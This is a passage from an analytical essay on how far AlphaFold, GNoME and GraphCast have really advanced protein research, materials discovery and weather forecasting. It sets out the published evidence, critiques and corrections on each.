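In the three years after the release, experimenters kept starting new projects and publishing them in leading journals at about the old rate. The flat count is also surprising because solving a structure by experiment can cost $100,000 or more, so free predictions could have put many experimenters out of work. Hill and Stein suggest that structural biologists may prefer the work they trained for, or that the experiments may still be worth doing because predictions contain errors and experimenters can choose the conditions, for example by solving a protein while it is bound to a particular drug.

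AlphaFold changed how researchers work out protein structures by X-ray crystallography. The pattern of X-rays that a crystal scatters lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct the structure. Researchers usually get round this by molecular replacement, taking the known structure of a similar protein as a first guess and refining it against the data. Before AlphaFold, this worked only if someone had already solved the structure of a similar protein, usually one that shared at least 30 per cent of the target's sequence.

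AlphaFold can supply the first guess at a protein's structure that molecular replacement needs. Among proteins with no detectable relative in the archive, the share solved by this method was just under half before AlphaFold's release and rose by 21 percentage points afterward. By early 2024, more than half of the molecular-replacement structures without a close relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about a tenth of the others. This is strong evidence that AlphaFold made a difficult step easier, because the change began when the predictions appeared and was largest where they offered the most. AlphaFold helped experimenters without replacing them, much as Aguirre hopes tools will do.

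### A shift towards neglected proteins

Most biologists who need a protein's structure work outside structural biology and want to know what the protein does, which others it binds and what goes wrong when it is faulty. To see whether AlphaFold had helped them, Hill and Stein used a curated catalogue of about 570,000 biologically important proteins, only 8 per cent of which had an experimental structure before July 2021. AlphaFold gave researchers little new information about that 8 per cent but a great deal about the rest.

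The two groups were very different to begin with. Proteins with known structures had attracted at least nine times as many papers on average, so comparing the number of papers added would be misleading. Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead. If *U* is the number of papers on previously unsolved proteins and *S* the number on solved ones, the effect they estimated is, in simplified form,

(*U* after / *U* before) / (*S* after / *S* before) − 1.

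The measure excludes papers that only reported a structure. Research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the others, and by 35 to 40 per cent in 2024 alone. Research on the two groups had been growing at similar rates before AlphaFold's release. By 2024, papers on the unsolved proteins were also about 50 per cent more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it less likely that some other event in 2021 caused the shift.

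The estimate is relative, so it shows where attention went but not how much research there was in total. A 20 per cent effect could mean that papers on unsolved proteins rose from 100 to 120 while papers on solved ones stayed at 1,000, or that the first figure stayed at 100 while the second fell to 833. Either way, biologists moved towards proteins they had neglected. This shift across a whole field is better evidence that a narrow system can alter a science than any number of users, but it does not show that research became faster.

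### How sperm recognises egg

One of those neglected proteins was Tmem81. Andrea Pauli's laboratory in Vienna, which studies fertilisation in zebrafish, had found a protein on the surface of the egg, named it Bouncer, and shown that fertilisation fails without it. The group did not know what Bouncer bound to on the sperm. Biologists knew that fertilisation requires several sperm proteins, including Izumo1 and Spaca6, but not how these proteins worked together.

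In *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates* (2024), Deneke, Blaha and colleagues used AlphaFold-Multimer, the version that predicts how proteins fit together. They paired each of four sperm proteins already known to matter in fertilisation with about 1,400 others made in the testis that are either secreted or sit in a cell membrane. AlphaFold-Multimer gave each of the roughly 5,600 pairs a confidence score for the predicted fit. The search pointed to Tmem81, which nobody had connected with fertilisation, and the program predicted that it formed a three-part complex with Izumo1 and Spaca6.

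The complex was still a hypothesis, because a prediction that two proteins fit together does not show that they meet in a living cell or that anything depends on it. Deneke and colleagues therefore disabled the gene for Tmem81, which made male zebrafish and male mice infertile. They also showed that the three proteins interact in zebrafish sperm. According to a project report on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the human versions also bind one another when cultured cells produce them. Neither Izumo1 nor Spaca6 could bind Bouncer alone, because the binding site for Bouncer exists only once the complex has formed.

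A second group found the same protein in a similar way. *Deep learning insights into the architecture of the mammalian egg-sperm fusion synapse* picked out TMEM81 for its structural resemblance to IZUMO1 and SPACA6, then used AlphaFold to predict a complex of these three proteins and two from the egg. The journal's editors judged the computational approach solid but the experimental validation incomplete. Both groups had a good candidate, but the Vienna study had stronger laboratory evidence.

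*The SPARK complex forms the molecular basis of vertebrate fertilization*, a preprint from May 2026, has since placed the three proteins in a larger assembly with two newly identified members. It reports that losing any one component makes male zebrafish and mice sterile. AlphaFold's contribution was still decisive, because it reduced thousands of possibilities to one worth months of breeding and testing. But people had discovered Bouncer, framed the question and chosen the candidates to screen.

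### Where a structure helps in making a drug

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein, called the target, and alter what it does. Hill and Stein explain the steps in developing a drug using the example of saquinavir, the first of a class of HIV drugs. First, researchers need evidence that the target matters to the disease. For HIV, researchers showed that the virus could not produce infectious particles without an enzyme called protease. A protein's structure can suggest what it does, but the evidence that it matters to the disease comes mainly from experiments on genes and cells.

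Structures are most useful in the next step, finding a molecule that binds to the target and improving it. Chemists can use a computer to test many molecules against the shape of the binding site, then take only the most promising into the laboratory. Once a molecule binds, the structure shows where a chemical change might make it fit better or bind less to other proteins. For example, after researchers published the structure of HIV protease in 1989, chemists designed molecules to fit its binding pocket.

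After that, the target's structure helps much less. Researchers test the compound in animals to learn how the body absorbs it and breaks it down and whether it is poisonous, and then test it in people. Saquinavir won approval in 1995, after six years, because regulators hurried during the AIDS epidemic, but the usual time is 10 to 15 years. On that usual schedule, a project that began with one of the first structures in AlphaFold's database would produce a drug between 2031 and 2036, so we can conclude little from the lack of one today.

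Early drug research should respond sooner. Hill and Stein checked ChEMBL, a public database of experiments that test whether small molecules act on particular proteins, and found no significant shift towards the proteins whose structures AlphaFold had revealed. The result is imprecise, and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished, so it doesn't rule out an effect. Still, the result contrasts with the clear change in basic research.

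Hill and Stein think the lack of a structure was probably only one of the obstacles to drug research on obscure proteins. They doubt another possible explanation, that the proteins that make good targets already had experimental structures, citing a US government programme's estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15 per cent. Drug research concentrates heavily on familiar proteins. ChEMBL holds 16,113 measurements for the serotonin transporter, the target of many antidepressants, but 99 per cent of the proteins in Hill and Stein's catalogue had none between 2017 and 2024. A company is unlikely to start work on an obscure protein just because its structure is available. Someone must first show that the protein contributes to a disease, and such basic research has been increasing since AlphaFold's release.

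### Isomorphic Labs and Insilico Medicine

DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to use AlphaFold to develop medicines, with Hassabis as its chief executive. Isomorphic helped develop AlphaFold 3 and has since built a larger system, IsoDDE, to support the whole drug design process. IsoDDE is proprietary, so outside scientists cannot examine it as they did AlphaFold 2.

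Investors and drug companies have shown confidence in Isomorphic. Fortune (2025) reported that the company signed agreements with Novartis and Eli Lilly in 2024 and raised $600 million in April 2025, its first outside funding. According to the blogger Dubach in *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, Novartis doubled its projects with the company to six, and Johnson & Johnson signed an agreement in January 2026. Novartis's decision is stronger evidence of confidence than Johnson & Johnson's because Novartis had already seen some of Isomorphic's work. But neither agreement shows that a compound works in patients.

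Isomorphic has been slower to reach patients than it hoped. Hassabis said in 2024 that its first drugs would enter trials by the end of 2025. The news site Agent Scout (2026) reported that the company's president, Max Jaderberg, told a London conference in April 2026 that it was still "gearing up to go into the clinic" with drugs for cancer and immune disease. The site gave the end of 2026 as the new expected date. Five years after Isomorphic was founded, there was no trial result by which to judge its approach.

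Insilico Medicine, a company with a similar business, is further ahead. On 23 January 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it to test ISM8969 in people with Parkinson's disease. The compound blocks a protein involved in inflammation. By June, Insilico had given it to the first volunteers in an Australian trial, according to Pharma Focus Asia's *Insilico Reaches First Clinical Milestone for AI-Developed NLRP3 Inhibitor ISM8969* (2026). The trial compares single and repeated doses with a placebo, mainly to find out whether the drug is safe and how the body handles it.

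Rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone a stage further. The disease progressively scars the lungs. Insilico used one set of AI tools to select the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. The company then ran a phase 2a trial in China, which randomly assigned patients to one of several doses or a placebo. The trial mainly tested safety. Lung function also improved on average in the highest-dose group, but the groups were small and the treatment short, so a larger trial must establish whether the drug slows the disease.

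Rentosertib is better evidence than AlphaFold that specialised AI can contribute to a new medicine, because AI helped to choose the target as well as the molecule. AlphaFold's users have to choose the target themselves, and according to Hill and Stein, this step is holding up research on newly revealed proteins.

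## Did GNoME discover 2.2 million new materials?

GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) is DeepMind's system for finding new inorganic crystals, which are used in batteries, solar panels and computer chips. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced that it had found 2.2 million new crystals, "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". They called 380,000 of these the most stable and therefore the best candidates for laboratories to make. Experimenters can check AlphaFold's predictions against proteins that already exist, but most of GNoME's crystals had never existed, as far as anyone knew. The claim that GNoME had discovered them rested on calculations of their energy.

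The announcement doesn't explain the 800-year figure, but it says earlier computer searches identified 28,000 new materials over about a decade, or about 2,800 a year. At that rate, 2.2 million would take about 786 years, so the comparison seems to be with earlier predictions, not laboratory work. It also uses the larger of GNoME's two totals. The 380,000 most stable crystals would take about 136 years.

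### What "stable" means

A crystal is stable, in the sense GNoME uses, if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging themselves into other compounds. Take two invented elements, A and B, and give each pure element an energy of zero. Suppose chemists know of one compound, AB, with an energy of −400 meV per atom. (A meV, or milli-electronvolt, is a very small unit of energy that suits single atoms.) Someone now proposes a second compound, A₃B. The same atoms could instead form AB and leftover A, with half of the atoms in each. The energy of that mixture is

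½ × (−400) + ½ × 0 = −200 meV per atom.

If A₃B has a computed energy of −150, it lies 50 meV above the mixture and would release energy by breaking down into it. If its energy is −230, it lies 30 meV below the mixture and counts as stable.

On a graph of energy against composition, the mixtures lie on straight lines between the stable compounds. Together these lines form the convex hull, which looks like a string pulled tight beneath all the points. With three or more elements, the lines become surfaces, but the test is the same.

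A new compound can leave an old one above the hull. Suppose A₂B turns out to have an energy of −360. The atoms of A₃B could then form A₂B and leftover A, with three quarters of them in A₂B, for an energy of ¾ × (−360) = −270. A₃B, at −230, is now 40 meV above the hull, although its own energy hasn't changed. This is why GNoME has two totals. All 2.2 million of its crystals fall below the hull drawn from earlier databases, but only 381,000 lie on the hull once it is updated to include the new crystals. Later discoveries will displace some of those, just as GNoME displaced at least 5,000 crystals that earlier databases had listed as stable.

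The hull describes the stability of crystals at absolute zero, but not how to make them. Some crystals above the hull exist, such as diamond, which has slightly higher energy than graphite but lasts indefinitely. Other crystals lie on the hull but may never form, because their ingredients react to produce something else first.

### How GNoME searches

Researchers usually compute a crystal's energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method from quantum mechanics. DFT is too slow to run on every conceivable crystal, so earlier projects mostly tried small variations on known ones. About 20,000 of the crystals in the main archive of experimental structures are stable by this calculation, and computer searches had raised the total to 48,000. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) used a neural network as a fast, rough substitute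 for DFT to select candidates for the full calculation.

The GNoME team generated candidates in two ways. The first started from a known crystal and swapped in other elements. The team loosened the usual rules to allow rarer swaps, and also allowed partial swaps, which replace only some of an element's atoms. This produced more than a billion candidates. The second way started from a chemical formula without a structure. When the network rated a formula as promising, software generated 100 random arrangements of its atoms and used DFT to adjust each one into a low-energy structure.

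GNoME's graph neural network links any two atoms in a crystal that are less than 4 Å apart. Over several steps it updates its description of each atom with information from the atom's neighbours, then combines the descriptions into an estimate of the crystal's energy. Ten networks estimated each candidate's energy, and the team took the median because single networks were unreliable on unfamiliar crystals. The team then used DFT to compute the energies of the candidates that passed. These results became training data for the next round, and the newly found stable crystals became starting points for more swaps. The team ran this cycle six times.

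The first networks were trained on about 69,000 materials and had an average error of 21 meV per atom, which fell to 11 by the end. The hit rate, the share of selected candidates that DFT confirmed as stable, rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent for candidates with a structure. For formulas alone it rose from under 3 per cent to 33 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in earlier work. This made the search much more efficient, but a hit meant only that the DFT result matched the network's prediction. No step in the cycle involved a laboratory, and computing an energy takes far less work than making a crystal, so predictions accumulated much faster than anyone could test them.

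When Merchant and colleagues recomputed some of the energies with a more accurate form of DFT, 84 per cent of the crystals with two or three elements stayed stable, as did 87 per cent of the four-element crystals they tested. GNoME had started from 2021 databases, and chemists had made new compounds since then, so the team also searched for GNoME's crystals among those that experimenters had made independently and found 736 matches.

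These matches are good evidence that some of the predictions are right. They don't show that GNoME helped anyone, since the chemists had worked without it. The 736 matches are 0.2 per cent of the 381,000 predictions, but that isn't a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the other predicted materials chemists had tried to make.

### What two chemists found in the list

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, proposed three criteria for an important prediction. It should be credible, meaning that someone could make the compound. It should be novel, meaning more than a trivial extension of what chemists know. And there should be some evidence of utility, which they require before they call a compound a material. They looked through the first 250 entries in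 a public selection of 2,047, then drew ten at random from the full released list of 384,870. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three criteria.

Cheetham and Seshadri's main objection concerns metals that are chemically similar. Terbium and samarium form ions with the same charge, and their radii differ by only about 4 per cent. GNoME's list includes TbSmSeO₂, in which each metal has its own set of positions in the crystal. Cheetham and Seshadri think it virtually certain that the two metals would mix at random across both sets. The product would then be a variant of a lanthanum compound whose structure chemists have known since 1960, with terbium and samarium in place of the lanthanum. The calculation does not account for this mixing because it assigns a single element to each position in a small repeating unit, at absolute zero. At the temperatures where chemists make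 such compounds, entropy usually favours the random mixture.

False ordering also shows up in statistics for the whole list. Putting two similar metals on separate positions makes a crystal less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list, which cover about a third of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types in the experimental archive lacks such a centre, and it covers about 1 per cent of structures. These statistics are stronger evidence than the individual examples because they don't depend on which entries the critics chose.

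Partial swaps are a likely source of the problem because they replace an element at only some of its positions in a crystal. Merchant and colleagues traced 232,477 of their 381,000 stable crystals to such swaps. Not all of these are errors, since some of the orderings will be real, as they are in the well-known double perovskite family.

Other entries have little practical use. The list includes 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium, protactinium and similar elements, which are radioactive and almost unobtainable. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 compounds contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The two groups make up nearly 11 per cent of the list. Merchant and colleagues also picked out 528 crystals that might conduct lithium ions in solid batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri found the examples encouraging but poorly suited to the job, because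 the elements that let lithium move easily through these crystals also tend to make them break down at battery voltages.

All ten of the randomly chosen entries resembled a structure already in the experimental archive, but ten is a small sample. If a quarter of the list had entirely new structures, a random draw of ten would still miss them all about one time in eighteen. Cheetham and Seshadri expected the list to contain some strikingly new compounds, though they had not yet found one. They also thought the method was sound, because the overall proportions of the elements were usually believable. *The Crystal Isometry Principle has made transparent the black boxes* (Widdowson and Kurlin, 2024) cites a review that found more than 1,000 pairs of identical entries in the list and thousands of near-duplicates.

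404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* quoted DeepMind as saying, "We stand by all claims made in Google DeepMind's GNoME paper." The company said that other scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that putting different elements into known structures was part of the design. The second point is fair, since chemists, including Cheetham and Seshadri, count a new composition in a familiar structure as a new compound. But it doesn't address the objection about disorder, because a random mixture of terbium and samarium would not be the crystal GNoME predicted. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, told the same outlet that the predictions included H₂O₁₁, a formula most high school students could see was wrong.

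### The robot laboratory

On the day DeepMind announced GNoME, a companion paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), seemed to show that machines could also make the new materials. It described the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which uses robots to produce inorganic powders. The researchers took compounds from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals, and checked their stability against DeepMind's data before giving them to the A-Lab. The experiment therefore did not test GNoME's list as a whole.

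For each target, models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and a temperature. Robotic arms mixed the powders, heated them and moved the product to an X-ray machine. Software then compared the X-ray pattern with the one expected from the target. If the target made up less than half of the product, the A-Lab worked out which reactions had gone wrong and tried other ingredients. The paper originally claimed that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days.

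In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the X-ray data for these products and two more that the A-Lab had made with human help. They concluded that none of the 43 was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered versions of the targets.

The error is easy to make with X-rays. An ordered crystal may differ from a disordered one only in a few faint extra peaks, and if the elements have similar numbers of electrons, even these can be too weak to see. So besides matching the pattern to the predicted crystal, a chemist has to show that no known compound, or mixture of known compounds, explains the pattern as well. Leeman and colleagues found that in many cases one did. Unlike GNoME, the A-Lab chose its own next experiments, which made it a little more like an agent. Its weak point was judging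 the results, which a person would normally have done.

In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They had rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers had examined that work. They confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials".

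The claim to have discovered dozens of new materials therefore no longer stands, but the two sides still disagree about what the A-Lab made. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a different, known compound. The corrected record does support the more modest claim that a robot laboratory can plan and carry out syntheses by itself. The A-Lab reached 63 per cent of its targets, although only 30 per cent of its 353 recipes worked. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of robotic research, gives a similar account of the episode.

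### Old methods against new ones

Chemists were swapping elements in known crystals long before GNoME, which raises the question of how much neural networks add. In *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, Szymanski and Bartel (2025) compared two simple methods with four generative models, which propose whole crystals much as an image generator produces pictures. The first simple method, random enumeration, puts randomly chosen elements into known structures and keeps the results whose electric charges can balance. The second, ion exchange, starts from a stable crystal and swaps elements that often replace each other in nature. Szymanski and Bartel took 500 crystals that were not in the Materials Project from each method and used DFT to calculate how many were stable.

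| Method | Stable | New type of structure |
|---|---|---|
| Ion exchange | 9.2% | 0% |
| MatterGen | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| CrystaLLM | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| FTCP | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| CDVAE | 1.8% | 8.2% |
| Random enumeration | 1.4% | 0% |

Ion exchange did three times as well as the best generative model, Microsoft's MatterGen. MatterGen's rate rose to 5.4 per cent with more training data. Only the generative models produced new types of structure, but none of those structures was stable. The generative models had a clearer advantage when the aim was a particular property. When Szymanski and Bartel asked for crystals with a band gap (an electronic property) near 3 electronvolts, 61 per cent of proposals from the generative model FTCP came close, compared with 37 per cent from ion exchange.

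Using a neural network to discard unpromising candidates before running DFT raised every method's share of stable crystals, to 15.2 per cent for ion exchange and 22.4 per cent for FTCP.

GNoME was not in the comparison, and its 80 per cent hit rate can't be compared with these figures because it came from different candidates and a different hull. But its design is close to ion exchange with a neural-network filter, and both the ion exchange and the filter did well here. The results suggest that much of GNoME's success came from an old method of proposing crystals, and that the network was mainly useful for choosing among them.

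### What laboratories have made

Briefly's *AI is dreaming up millions of new materials. Are they any good?*, a digest of an October 2025 feature in the journal Nature, quotes Cheetham as saying "we found quite a lot of things that were ridiculous". The feature also described a move towards more selective tools. Tian Xie, who led the work on MatterGen, told Nature that generating crystals to meet a chosen specification was much more efficient than creating millions of candidates by brute force.

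Selective tools such as MatterGen can run into the same problem. Its best-known proposal is TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. When researchers made it, its resistance to compression was within 20 per cent of the predicted value. But *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that chemists had already made a disordered form of it in 1971.

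Di Gianluca and colleagues, physicists at the University of Florida, also ran one of the few broad laboratory tests of such predictions. They picked 34 three-element compounds that calculations had placed on or near the hull, and tried to make each one by melting its elements together with an electric arc. The predictions came from three public databases, not GNoME's release, but were based on the same kind of calculation.

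Only eight of the 34 formed an ordered crystal of the right composition, and two of those had a different structure from the one predicted. Other chemists had already reported three of the eight, and only three were wholly new compounds. Ten targets produced a disordered structure related to the predicted one, though for three of these the X-ray data could not rule out the ordered crystal. Eleven separated into several substances. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

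Of the 34 targets, 11 passed three checks that take little computation: a model predicted a low chance of disorder, the material lay below the hull in one of the databases, and, in a simulation, its atoms stayed in place when they vibrated. All eight successes were among these 11. The checks look like a useful filter, but the team identified them by looking back over the same 34 results, so they still need to be tested on new targets.

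Other groups' results vary widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds by keeping to a single, well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15. Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, describes a project that chose six targets from an AI system's predictions and ended with one new crystal, made of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. Di Gianluca and colleagues say that this crystal was not one of the predicted compounds. The most successful team used the most chemical knowledge in choosing its targets, as Cheetham and Seshadri had recommended.

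At the end of 2026, the evidence for GNoME's own discoveries is limited. The 736 matches remain the main evidence that its crystals can exist. According to a blog post by Winsome Marketing, a second-hand source, DeepMind also points to several previously unknown caesium compounds that chemists made with guidance from GNoME's structures. The post doesn't name the compounds. *From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review of AI in materials research, puts the number of AI-predicted crystals made so far at several hundred, out of millions. No battery, chip or other product is known to use a material that GNoME found first.

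Merchant and colleagues also used the calculations to train a second network, which simulates how atoms move. It could pick out good ion conductors among 623 compositions that were not in its training data. Its predictions were checked against other simulations rather than real samples, but the network may help researchers decide which compounds to make.

GNoME is therefore much weaker evidence for the tool argument than AlphaFold. It greatly expanded the list of crystals worth considering, and the list could still prove valuable. If chemists could make only one in ten of the 381,000, that would be about 38,000 compounds, nearly twice the 20,000 stable crystals known from experiments before GNoME. But nobody knows the true share or which crystals it includes, and people still have to make each compound and measure its properties.

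## Has GraphCast made physics-based weather forecasting unnecessary?

GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, makes predictions that forecasters can check within days, whereas chemists may never test most of GNoME's crystals. GraphCast also faced stronger competition than GNoME or AlphaFold, because weather services already had computer forecasts that worked well and had been improving for decades.

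### Forecasting with physics

In numerical weather prediction, a computer divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how the temperature, pressure, wind and moisture at each point will change. When GraphCast appeared, the leading system of this kind was HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its grid points are 0.1 degrees apart, or about 11 kilometres at the equator.

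The computer first needs a complete picture of the current weather. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure only part of the atmosphere, and their readings contain errors. ECMWF therefore takes its previous forecast for the present moment and corrects it with new observations, a process called data assimilation. Suppose the previous forecast gave 14 °C for some town, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 11 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree. If the two errors are unrelated, the best estimate weights each figure by one over the square of its error:

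(14 × ¼ + 11 × 1) / (¼ + 1) = 11.6 °C.

The real calculation handles millions of values at once. Correcting the temperature in one place also changes the estimated pressure and wind nearby, because physical laws connect the three.

From this starting state, the computer uses equations for the movement of air, heat and water to work out how fast each value is changing. It then calculates what the weather will be a few minutes later and repeats the process from there. A ten-day HRES forecast takes about an hour on a supercomputer, according to *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). *GraphCast* also notes that this method improves with more computing power or better equations, but has no direct way to learn from the huge archive of past weather.

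### How GraphCast replaces the equations

GraphCast needs the same kind of starting state but uses a neural network instead of the equations. Its input is the current weather and the weather six hours earlier. Each of these states contains about 236 million numbers, with 227 values at each of 1,038,240 grid points. The points are about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. Five of the values at each point describe the surface, and the rest are six values for each of 37 levels of the atmosphere.

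Like GNoME's network, GraphCast passes information along links between points. If it linked only neighbouring grid points, information about a distant weather system would need hundreds of steps to cross an ocean. Lam and colleagues therefore used a mesh with links of many lengths. They started with an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces, and divided each triangle into four smaller ones. After six rounds, the mesh had 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe. They kept the long links from the early rounds as well as the short ones from the last, so each point receives information from near and far in the same step.

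GraphCast gathers the grid values onto the mesh, passes information along the links 16 times and converts the result back to the grid. The output is the predicted change in the weather over the next six hours. GraphCast adds this change to the current weather and uses the result as input for the next step. Forty steps produce a ten-day forecast.

Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on data for 1979 to 2017 from ERA5, ECMWF's archive of past weather. At first, they penalised errors only in the next six-hour step. They then gradually extended this to chains of 12 steps, or three days, so that the network also learned to cope with errors in its own earlier output.

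### The contest with HRES

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on the weather of 2018, which was not in the training data. They chose 69 quantities, such as the temperature at a given level, and checked each at 20 lead times between 12 hours and ten days, giving 1,380 targets. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90.3 per cent of the targets, and the difference was statistically significant on 89.9 per cent.

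These figures show how often GraphCast was more accurate than HRES, but not by how much. On the best-known target, the large-scale pattern of pressure about halfway up through the mass of the atmosphere, its error was roughly 7 to 14 per cent smaller. The 1,380 targets also overlap heavily, since a forecast that is right about the wind at one level will usually be right at the next. HRES did better mainly on targets in the stratosphere, far above the weather people experience. GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7 per cent of targets below the two highest levels. The comparison left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data have known errors.

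The difference in computing time is larger. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's specialised chips. It is faster partly because it computes less. HRES has a finer grid, 137 vertical levels instead of 37, and output for every hour. GraphCast also took about four weeks to train on 32 chips, and it still has to be given the starting state of the atmosphere. But the training is done only once, and each forecast then takes so little computing that a weather service can run a great many of them.

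### Blurring and ensembles

GraphCast's training minimised the average squared error, which can favour unrealistic forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and winds will reach 40 metres per second in the town it hits and 10 in the other. A forecaster who picks one town will be right half the time and wrong by 30 in both towns the other half, for an average squared error of 450. Forecasting 25 for both towns is always wrong by 15, for an average squared error of 225. The training therefore favours the second forecast, although it describes weather that cannot happen and understates the danger to both towns.

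For this reason, GraphCast's forecasts become smoother as uncertainty grows over the ten days. HRES does not blur, because its equations always produce one definite outcome. To check whether blurring explained GraphCast's advantage, Lam and colleagues smoothed both sets of forecasts by whatever amount gave the smallest error. GraphCast was still more accurate on 88 per cent of targets, so blurring did not fully account for its advantage. But someone deciding whether to evacuate a town needs to know how bad the storm could be, and a blurred forecast is a poor guide to that.

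Weather services deal with uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting state or in how they develop. In the example, about half the forecasts in a good ensemble would show the storm hitting each town, and all would show a dangerous storm. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble is called ENS. GraphCast's successors at DeepMind also produce ensembles. GenCast uses diffusion, as AlphaFold 3 does, to produce one possible state of the weather at a time. WeatherNext 2 uses functional generative networks (FGN), a method that combines four separately trained networks and adds random variations inside each one.

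FGN's training minimises the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards an honest spread of forecasts. For one quantity at one place, the score is

average |*x* − *y*| − ½ × average |*x* − *x*′|,

where *y* is what happened and *x* and *x*′ are forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble. Lower is better. If every forecast gives 25 for the first town, the first average is 15 and the second is zero, so the score is 15. If half the forecasts give 40 and half give 10, both averages are 15 and the score falls to 7.5. The training now favours sharp storms in different places over a weak one spread across both.

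Speed also matters because it allows larger ensembles, which are less likely to miss rare outcomes. If an outcome has a 1 per cent chance, a perfect ensemble of 50 forecasts will miss it about 60 per cent of the time, while one of 1,000 will almost never miss it. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company's cyclone system, which produced 50 forecasts at a time in 2025, now produces 1,000. However, a larger ensemble helps only if the network can produce the dangerous outcome.

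### Weather that broke the record

Forecasts matter most in extreme weather, but extremes make up so little of the archive that a model can score well overall and still get them wrong. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines conditions outside the range of the training data. For each land grid point outside Antarctica and each calendar month, it takes the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, and counts any later value beyond those limits as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave covering many grid points could account for thousands of the heat records.

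Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with GraphCast and two Chinese networks, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, and also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for everyday forecasting. The networks mostly beat HRES across all 2020 weather, but HRES beat all of them on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast range, and the results for 2018 were similar. The gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead or less. Blurring is weakest at short range, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

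The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as one would expect if their forecasts could hardly go beyond the old record. A network that never forecasts more than the previous high of 38 °C will be at least 2 degrees too low on a day that reaches 40 and at least 5 too low on a day that reaches 43. Zhang and colleagues describe the pattern as a soft cap. HRES also tended to underestimate heat and wind records, but much less, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

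A test restricted to days when a record fell could unfairly favour a model that forecasts extremes too often, so Zhang and colleagues repeated it with events chosen from the forecasts instead of the observations, and also counted false alarms. HRES still performed better. The study's main gap is that it includes no ensemble systems such as GenCast or WeatherNext 2. Zhang and colleagues expect these to have similar trouble because they learn from the same archive, but did not test this.

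### Training without strong hurricanes

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, examined the cause directly by changing a network's training data. Tropical cyclones, called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific, fall into five categories of strength, and stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre. Sun and colleagues trained one version of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on the full ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. They trained a second version without any sample that had a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, which excluded nearly all storms of Category 3 and above and about a quarter of the data. A third version lost the same amount of data but kept the strong storms, to test whether a smaller training set was enough to make the forecasts worse.

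They then tested the three versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The full version and the one with randomly reduced data both forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though the storms they predicted were somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms failed to forecast this growth, and when it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it predicted a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a devastating Category 5, and nothing in its output indicated an error. Its forecasts of ordinary weather and of the storms' paths were about as good as the full version's, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

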